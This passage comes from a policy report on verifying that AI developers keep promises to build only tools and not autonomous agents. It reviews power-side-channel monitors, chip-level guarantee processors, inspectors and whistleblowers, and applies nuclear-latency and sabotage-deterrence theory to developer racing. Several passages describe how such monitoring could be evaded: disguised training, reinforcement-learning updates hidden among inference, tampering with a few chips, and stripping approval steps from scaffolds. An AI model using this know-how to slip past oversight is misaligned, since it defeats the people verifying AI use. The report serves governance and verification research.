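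An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Across 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. The weight update was the easiest step to recognise. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, and probably a permanent presence on site.

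In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes a method in which the operator declares what a chip does, inspectors record the current it draws while doing that work, and a monitor then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson's monitor learned only from recordings of a chip generating text, reading prompts and standing idle. In a test, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden in ordinary text generation, some as short as five seconds. Forty-seven began while an earlier alarm was still on, and the median delay for the rest was three seconds. This approach is attractive for a tool-only commitment because inspectors would not have to predict every form that a conversion might take.

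If the monitor's recordings leave out some declared work, it may raise a false alarm whenever the chip does that work. Other faults in the recordings can make it miss training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they arranged themselves. Kimpson used one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters. A company that serves many models to many kinds of customer would have far more work to declare and record.

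A single power meter for a whole data centre would be less intrusive. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls in step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs this way, with a 1% false-alarm rate, though only in simulated data. The method looks for one dominant run, and the simulated background always includes several small training and fine-tuning runs, so it would probably miss a conversion as small as Kimi-Dev's.

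None of the four studies reports a test on reinforcement learning, which a leading developer would probably use to make its strongest agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that such training spends most of its time generating attempts, which is inference. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the attempts and the updates often run on separate systems. So most of the chips in such a run might appear to be serving customers.

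There would still be updates to detect. In the SWE-Gym study, for example, each of the 80 steps included one. Monitors on every chip might detect them, but monitors on only a sample could miss the few chips that did the updating. Detecting an update would also show only that training had happened. A developer could declare a run as an improvement to its coding assistant, and the current would not show whether the model was learning to give single answers or to work unsupervised for hours.

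### Telling an agent from a tool

These experiments do not compare agents with tools, and under their categories a running agent counts as inference. An agent may differ slightly from a tool because its input grows with each step and its model waits while commands run, but a chatbot that reads long documents and searches the web shows similar patterns. To recognise a closed loop with any confidence, inspectors would need records of what the software did, including tool requests, results and approvals.

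*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already used commercially, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, because that state controls the machines that produce the records.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores one way around this. The operator would use fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster to prove to an auditor that the cluster ran no undeclared work. The method does not establish whether the declared work was allowed, so an agent's calls to its model might still pass as ordinary queries unless someone examined their contents.

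### Chips that report on themselves

Special chips could make the software conversions more visible. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. This "guarantee processor" would have access to everything entering or leaving the AI chip. It could issue signed statements, for instance that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the details.

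It could also enforce rules. A developer's weights could be encrypted so that they ran only on approved chips with particular safeguards, such as an approval step. Editing ordinary software would not remove that step, so the developer would have to tamper with a chip or obtain an unencrypted copy of the weights. The conversion would then be as hard to explain innocently as opening a private uranium mine under the 1946 plan. The chip could still verify only that an approval had arrived, not that a person had thought about it.

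Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain unsolved. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that chips able to meter their own use in a trustworthy way don't yet exist even as working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in all.

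These chips would also protect better against large frauds than small ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one finished chip in every thousand. These tests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 6% chance if there were 64, the number in the earlier estimate for Kimi-Dev. They accept that a few compromised chips are enough to break rules on post-training, and that one may be enough to extract a model. They would therefore add a register of chips and data centres, staff from each major bloc at the factories, and help from intelligence agencies.

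### Inspectors and employees

Resident inspectors could notice things that no probe would detect. They could read proposed changes to a scaffold, ask why an approval step had been removed, and sit in on planning meetings. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies would be well placed to do this.

Employees could report a plan before anyone acted on it. Suppose each person who knows about a conversion has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in time. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 14% if three people know and 79% if 30 do. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why staff reports are better protection against a big training run, which more people would know about, than against a small change to the software. A commitment could make reports more likely by protecting employees from dismissal and prosecution and letting them contact inspectors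 directly. Kimpson and colleagues point out that this channel requires trust in the operator's own people.

The table sets these methods beside the billing and usage records that cloud companies already keep.

| Method | What it could reveal | Maturity in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Large jobs on rented chips | In commercial use | Do not cover a developer's own data centres |
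| Chip counters | Training | Tested on nine kinds of chip | Operator could falsify them |
| Current probe | Training, or any undeclared work | Tested on one chip | Needs physical access |
| Power meter for a data centre | One dominant training run | Simulated | Likely to miss small runs |
| Input and output fingerprints | Undeclared work | Research | Do not show whether declared work is allowed |
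| Guarantee processors | Training, unapproved use of weights | Proposal | Years from wide use |
| Resident inspectors | All three conversions | Proposal | Learn many secrets |
| Protected staff reports | All three conversions, and plans | Needs law more than technology | Few people may know |

In Ansari's survey of hardware, the methods that treaties need most are the least mature. This is even worse for a tool-only commitment, because the most tested methods detect training, and a developer who has an old agent's weights doesn't need to train.

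### What monitoring gives away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. A state must see enough of its rival's activity to be confident that the rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. If no level of access reassures one side without endangering the other, both may prefer an arms race.

Distinguishing a tool from an agent requires especially revealing access. Tool requests could contain customers' private documents and the laboratory's own research. Even a probe on a power cable, installed to show a rival whether a chip is training, might reveal enough to help the rival steal the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used similar physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

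Their classifier did almost as well with only one in every 256 of the original measurements. So the two sides could agree on a sensor that recorded no more than that, although a coarser record may still contain secrets.

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder to reach. In his example, the United States and China declare large training runs to each other. Better analysis of the data would help each side detect cheating, but also infer the other's research schedule, military work and chip shortages. Fearing this, each side would release less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would make the other side more fearful.

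No instrument can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both figures as political judgements about the remaining uncertainty. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators of a tool-only commitment could reach a similar compromise, monitoring large training runs but not scaffolds, because nobody could agree on how to inspect scaffolds.

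Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that let the monitored party check what inspectors have collected and kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. He also argues that fear and doubt feed each other without measuring the effect, so his account doesn't show how strong it would be. Katzke and Futerman expect states to tolerate a good deal of leakage when the alternative is a race to superintelligence. That seems right if the parties believe in the danger, but a government that sees a tool-only promise as mainly a commercial restriction would have much less reason to open its laboratories.

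The problem is milder within one country. A company's inspector would be a regulator rather than a military rival, and the law can require the regulator to keep what it learns secret. A company also can't refuse access as easily as a state can.

### After the alarm

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that a chip did something its operator had not declared. The cause might be forbidden training, scientific computing or a mistake. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

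Monitoring could produce a great many false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and react only when many chips triggered them together, though this might let small conversions through. If this left one serious false alarm a week, and a developer attempted a conversion once in ten years, there would still be about 520 false alarms for every real one.

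The first response therefore has to be easy enough to repeat hundreds of times. The operator could, for example, pause the job, preserve its records and explain the job within a few hours. If the explanation was poor, inspectors could rerun part of the declared work to check whether the results matched, or visit the site the same day. Daley calls for a rapid challenge process of this sort, followed by graduated consequences such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. He also wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach.

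A five-day conversion allows 120 hours for all of this. Kimpson's result suggests detection could take seconds, so most of the delay would come from people. A body that deliberated for months, as the IAEA's board has done over Iran, would be too slow. The agreement would have to make the early steps automatic. It could also treat a refusal to pause or to admit inspectors as a breach, so the accusers would not have to prove that the job was an agent.

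Hardware could make the pause automatic too. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless they receive a regular update, perhaps every three months. To interrupt a five-day conversion, the updates would have to come every day or two. Whoever controlled the updates could then shut down another country's AI industry, including the tools its hospitals and banks use, so states might well refuse such chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict another's chips.

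*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists an institution to settle disputes and penalise violations as a necessary part of an AI agreement, separate from technical verification. Katzke and Futerman think fear of war might be enough to deter a superintelligence project. The developer of a modest coding agent is unlikely to fear war over it, so deterrence would require smaller but fairly certain penalties.

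Those penalties matter more for some kinds of conversion than for others. If the alarm comes early in a long training run, stopping the run leaves the developer with an unfinished agent, so it gains little by cheating. But a developer that already has an agent's weights gets a working agent as soon as it closes the loop. Even an immediate alarm comes too late to prevent that, though inspectors can still interrupt the agent's work.

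## When several parties hold the same option

So far, this report has considered one party converting its tools while the others try to notice and respond. If several developers hold the same parts, each could answer a conversion with one of its own. Nuclear strategists have argued since 1946 about a similar situation, in which nobody has the bomb but many countries could quickly build one. Some think this would discourage cheating, and others think it would turn every crisis into a race to build one.

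### Deterrence without weapons

Under the 1946 plan for atomic energy, an international authority would have run plants inside individual countries, but it could not have stopped a host country's army from seizing them. According to Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, the planners proposed spreading the plants among the major powers so that if one country seized its plants, the others could seize theirs and nobody would gain a monopoly.

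The American writer Jonathan Schell based his proposal in *The Abolition* (1984) on this idea. Countries would destroy all their nuclear weapons, but they could not destroy the knowledge of how to make them. Schell wanted a treaty to permit and regulate preparations for making new weapons, so that each major power stayed in an agreed state of readiness. He called this "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory". A country that rearmed would soon face rearmed rivals and gain nothing.

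The main benefit would be time. A review in *Peace Calendar* explains that existing weapons could destroy everyone in a moment, whereas countries without any would need months or years to rebuild them. Schell still relied on rearmament as the last resort. In his later essay *The Power of Abolition*, he wrote that if Russia broke such an agreement, other countries could stop it only by returning to nuclear arms.

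Michael Mazarr described a less drastic version in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and in a book he edited two years later. Countries would take their weapons apart but keep the warheads, missiles and guidance sets, and could rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Developers that hold every part of an agent and could convert in ten days are close to this position.

### Why a disarmed world might be nervous

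The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped create the theory of deterrence, thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than one with some. Before India had an arsenal, he compared its position to that of Switzerland, which didn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. On this view, a country's nuclear strength is how many weapons it could have by any given date, and disarmament only delays when it could have them.

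Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argues that after disarmament "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." If a major war seemed likely, every responsible government would assume that the others were about to rearm, so it would start too. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' plants, or threaten to unless they let its inspectors in to dismantle them. Each country would therefore keep rearmament plans ready, practise them and maintain a list of foreign plants to attack.

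Schelling also saw that a weapon kept in pieces gives an enemy more targets, since destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together would disable it. An agent kept in pieces has a similar weakness in its data centres, which are large and hard to hide, though its owner can copy the weights to many places.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons kept the peace, objected that only finished weapons deter. He imagined a country that seized a city before its rivals could rebuild their arsenals. Once rearmed, the rivals would have to threaten nuclear war to get one city back, and the aggressor might not believe them. Waltz also expected countries to worry constantly about falling behind in how fast they could rearm.

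Mazarr replied that a race to rebuild need not end in an attack, because countries were very unlikely to plan on launching weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford finds this too confident. Unless the slower country's plants could survive an attack, the faster one would have a strong reason to strike while only it was armed, whatever its official plans were.

The strategist Herman Kahn thought that an ability to rearm quickly would make cheating on arms control less profitable. But he also warned against disarming too far, because a few hidden bombs matter little against a rival with hundreds and a great deal against one with none. Similarly, as long as anyone can download a fairly good agent, a developer that secretly builds one gains only from what its agent does better than the public ones.

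### What latency has bought

Nobody has tried a world of virtual arsenals, but many countries have had latency while others had bombs. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, used these countries to test whether latency brings any benefits. He and his colleagues identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites built in 33 countries since the 1940s.

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the book's opening chapter, describes three ways latency might deter an enemy. A country can threaten to build a bomb if someone attacks it, or to build one and then use it. It can also be so close to having a bomb that its enemies can't be sure it doesn't already have one. A Yugoslav general made the first kind of threat in 1977, when he said that whether his country started making atomic bombs depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

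One of Fuhrmann's tests covers pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010. He used their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were, and estimated how this changed after one of the two acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant. To separate the plant's effect from other trends, he used statistical methods to compare these pairs with similar pairs in which neither country had acquired such a plant. He also classified each nuclear programme as restrained or racing towards a weapon.

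| | Restrained programme | Programme racing towards a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the rivals' policies | 8–12% better, for at least six years | 10–32% worse |
| Crises and conflict | Fewer crises | Much less reliable deterrence |
| Rivals' reactions | Less likely to build weapons | Preventive attacks and arms races |

These results support Schell if everyone stays restrained and Schelling if somebody seems to be racing. However, UN votes are an indirect measure of influence, and a shift in votes doesn't prove that anyone was deterred. The classification also depends on judging what a government was aiming for. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025, although its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani had said that attacking the country after it mastered the fuel cycle would be foolhardy. Fuhrmann's theory can explain the attack, since both governments saw Iran as heading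 for a bomb, but the theory would be hard to refute if people decided only after an attack whether the victim had looked restrained.

Latency can also help a country bargain. In 1975, American intelligence noticed that several allies were using the prospect of a bomb to get concessions from Washington. According to Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea at various times wanted more military help, and Japan wanted Okinawa back. A developer with tool-only obligations could bargain the same way, for instance by hinting that it might convert unless a government relaxed its export controls on chips.

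In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) uses case studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran to examine when the ability to build a bomb gives a country bargaining power. He finds that getting closer to a bomb rarely brings more of it. Other countries must believe both the country's threat to build a bomb and its promise to stop if it gets what it wants. The promise becomes harder to believe as the country gets closer to a bomb. A country is in the best bargaining position around when it becomes able to make its own bomb material.

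An essay in War on the Rocks puts more weight on speed, arguing that a short path to a bomb makes threats more believable because others have less chance to intervene. Volpe and Fuhrmann may disagree partly because Volpe is mainly interested in countries that want something new, while Fuhrmann is more interested in countries that want to be left alone. Both think reassurance is necessary. By Volpe's reasoning, a developer that could convert in ten days would be in a poor position to bargain, because everyone would believe it could convert but few would believe it would hold back.

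### Two developers and a rumour

Suppose two developers, A and B, have both promised to build only tools. They have equally good models, environments, scaffolds and chips, and each could convert its tools into an agent in ten days. B secretly starts on day 0, and A finds out and starts on day 4. B then has a working agent on day 10 and A has one on day 14.

B's lead is four days, the time A took to find out and start. It would still be four days if each of them needed 100 days to convert. If A had fewer parts and needed 60 days while B needed ten, A would finish on day 64, and B would have had the only agent for 54 days. So when two parties are equally close to an agent, the lead depends on how soon one discovers the other's conversion, not on how fast they convert. A longer conversion still helps, because it gives A more time to object or call in inspectors before B finishes.

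Whether four days matters depends on how much the agent speeds up research. By the earlier formula for research leads, B would gain four days of progress if its agent doubled the speed of research and 36 days if it made research ten times as fast.

Now suppose A hears only a rumour that B has begun. A can start converting at once or wait and check. The table gives invented values for A in three situations.

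| Outcome for A | The lead soon fades | The lead lasts | The lead lasts and is worth more than mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither converts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The rumour is true and A converts at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The rumour is false and A converts | 4, because B soon catches up | 8 | 12 |
| The rumour is true and A waits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A should convert if the chance that the rumour is true exceeds | 86% | 33% | 0% |

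The last row comes from comparing A's average result from converting with its average result from waiting. If *q* is the chance that the rumour is true, then in the middle column A should wait as long as:

10(1 − q) ≥ 4q + 8(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3

If the lead soon fades, A can check almost any rumour before converting, because a delay of a few days does it little harm. In that case, Schell's argument works. If the lead lasts, A should convert even when the rumour is probably false. B can make the same calculation about A, so each has to worry about what the other has heard.

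Suppose A thinks there is a 2% chance that B is converting. It then hears a rumour that is 20 times as likely to reach it if B is converting than if B is not. The chance rises to 29%, which is still low enough for A to wait. Next, A learns that B has moved its customers off a large cluster. If that is twice as likely during a conversion as at other times, the chance rises to 45%, and A should convert. But B may have cleared the cluster only to be ready, because it had heard that A was nervous. Two developers that both wanted to keep their promises would then have started a race.

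In the last column, A should convert without waiting for a rumour. The payoffs there have the same order as in Gan's example. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute this order to the view that countries should race to build AI as capable as the best humans. They reject that view, partly because it leaves out the risk of catastrophe and partly because the winner may not be able to dominate everyone else.

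The table also assumes that A hears the rumour in time. If B is already four days ahead and a four-day lead is enough to win, converting won't save A. A would have to stop B's conversion, or would have needed to start its own earlier, on even weaker evidence.

There are two other differences from Schell's world. A rebuilt nuclear arsenal deters because its owner can retaliate with it, whereas A's agent may only allow A to keep up. The prospect of A catching up would discourage B if B wanted a lead, but not if B just wanted to sell agents, because B could still make money after A had converted too. When agents are very profitable, equal latency might therefore not produce a standoff. Instead, one developer would convert and the other would follow, which would end the commitment.

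### Deterring with sabotage

A could also threaten to sabotage B's conversion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a similar threat for superintelligence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tries to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles.

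One clear advantage of the threat for a tool-only commitment is that even a party too afraid of agents to build its own could credibly make that threat.

However, the saboteur has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, though the easiest things to watch, are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing than its American rivals. A government could miss a breakthrough like this, or attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Progress may also be too fast and spread over too many laboratories to check, and spying could itself provoke a conflict. If each side expects the other to strike on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

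The last column of the table shows how much this matters. There, converting alone is worth 12 and mutual restraint is worth 10. Suppose successful sabotage leaves the victim with 2. If *p* is the chance of sabotage for a developer that converts, and *f* is the chance for one that keeps its promise, then the threat works only if:

10 − 8f ≥ 12 − 10p, or p ≥ 0.2 + 0.8f

If honest developers are never attacked by mistake, the condition holds when converters face at least a 20% chance of sabotage. If honest developers face a 25% chance, converters must face at least 40%. If a rival can't tell the two apart, *p* equals *f* and the condition holds only when sabotage is certain, and even then honest developers do no better than converters.

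Converting tools into an agent comes close to this worst case, because it may use the same chips, in the same buildings, as an ordinary chatbot. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise that states should avoid attacking data centres that only serve consumers, and want states to get better at telling the difference. AI Frontiers doubts that the United States or China could make that distinction both accurately and in time. An attack would also cut off B's customers, and B could start again elsewhere if it had a copy of the weights. Sabotage might therefore work better against a long training run than against a developer that only has to load an old agent.

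### Telling a hedger from an ordinary business

In the scenario, a rumour would worry A less if A thought B had acquired its parts in the ordinary course of business. Ford likewise distinguishes between countries that keep the ability to rearm as a policy and countries that have it simply because they have a nuclear industry.

Outsiders react to who holds the equipment as well as to the equipment itself. In a later paper, Ford observes that people don't worry much about Germany's part in the uranium enrichment group URENCO but do worry about Iran's enrichment. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to benefit from latency, because few observers believe that any of them is running a secret bomb programme.

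A useful way to judge an AI developer is to ask whether a business with no interest in agents would have made the same choices. Such a business would buy enough chips for its customers and some spare capacity for busy periods. It would have little reason to leave a huge cluster idle, build training environments for work that none of its products do, or pay engineers to practise switching the cluster from customers to training. None of these three things would prove an intention to convert, since businesses make bad forecasts and explore products they never sell, but a developer that did all three would need to explain why.

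Ordinary latency is less alarming than deliberate hedging, but it also deters less. A developer that has never planned a conversion may take months to complete one when it needs to respond in days. Schell's system would require every major party to hedge openly and to about the same degree. Harald Müller, a German political scientist whom Ford quotes, disliked this feature of virtual arsenals because it would create permanent staffs with an interest in preserving the option.

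### How a party could show restraint

A developer could announce that it isn't hedging, but a developer that is hedging would announce the same thing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the paper's methods apply here.

One way for a developer to make its promise not to convert more credible is to "tie one's hands" by depositing money that it would lose if it broke the promise. If having the only agent was worth $50 billion to the developer and it expected an 80% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $62.5 billion to deter it.

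Patell and Guest point out two weaknesses in such promises. If the prize grows, a penalty that once seemed large may become trivial. In the example, a developer whose tools improved until a lead was worth $500 billion would give up its deposit. Intentions can also change. A sincere chief executive or president may have a successor who wants to convert, or may become more ambitious as the prize gets closer.

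The other method is to make the forbidden action difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A tool developer could delete its old agents' weights, install slow connections between its chips, or run its largest cluster jointly with a rival whose staff would notice a conversion. These steps don't depend on anyone's intentions, so a new chief executive could not quickly reverse them. An ordinary tool business would also lose much less by taking them than a hedger would, because only the hedger wants the option they remove. A developer that is willing to take them therefore gives some evidence of restraint, although outsiders could not fully verify the deletion.

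A developer that does this alone loses its ability to answer another party's conversion. If A needed 60 days to convert and B still needed ten, A's restraint would make cheating more attractive to B. The parties would have to give up the same parts at the same time, so that their conversion times grew together. In the scenario, if both needed 60 days and A still took four days to discover B's conversion, B's lead would still be only four days, but inspectors would have 56 days to stop the conversion instead of six.

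Even then, a serious crisis might convince both parties that the commitment was about to fail. Schelling suggested that rival countries in this position might agree to rearm together, each building a small arsenal under the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament. A and B could similarly agree in advance that if either lost confidence in the other, both would convert on the same day, with inspectors present and a limit on the chips each could use. This would end the tool-only commitment, but neither party would have to convert first out of fear.
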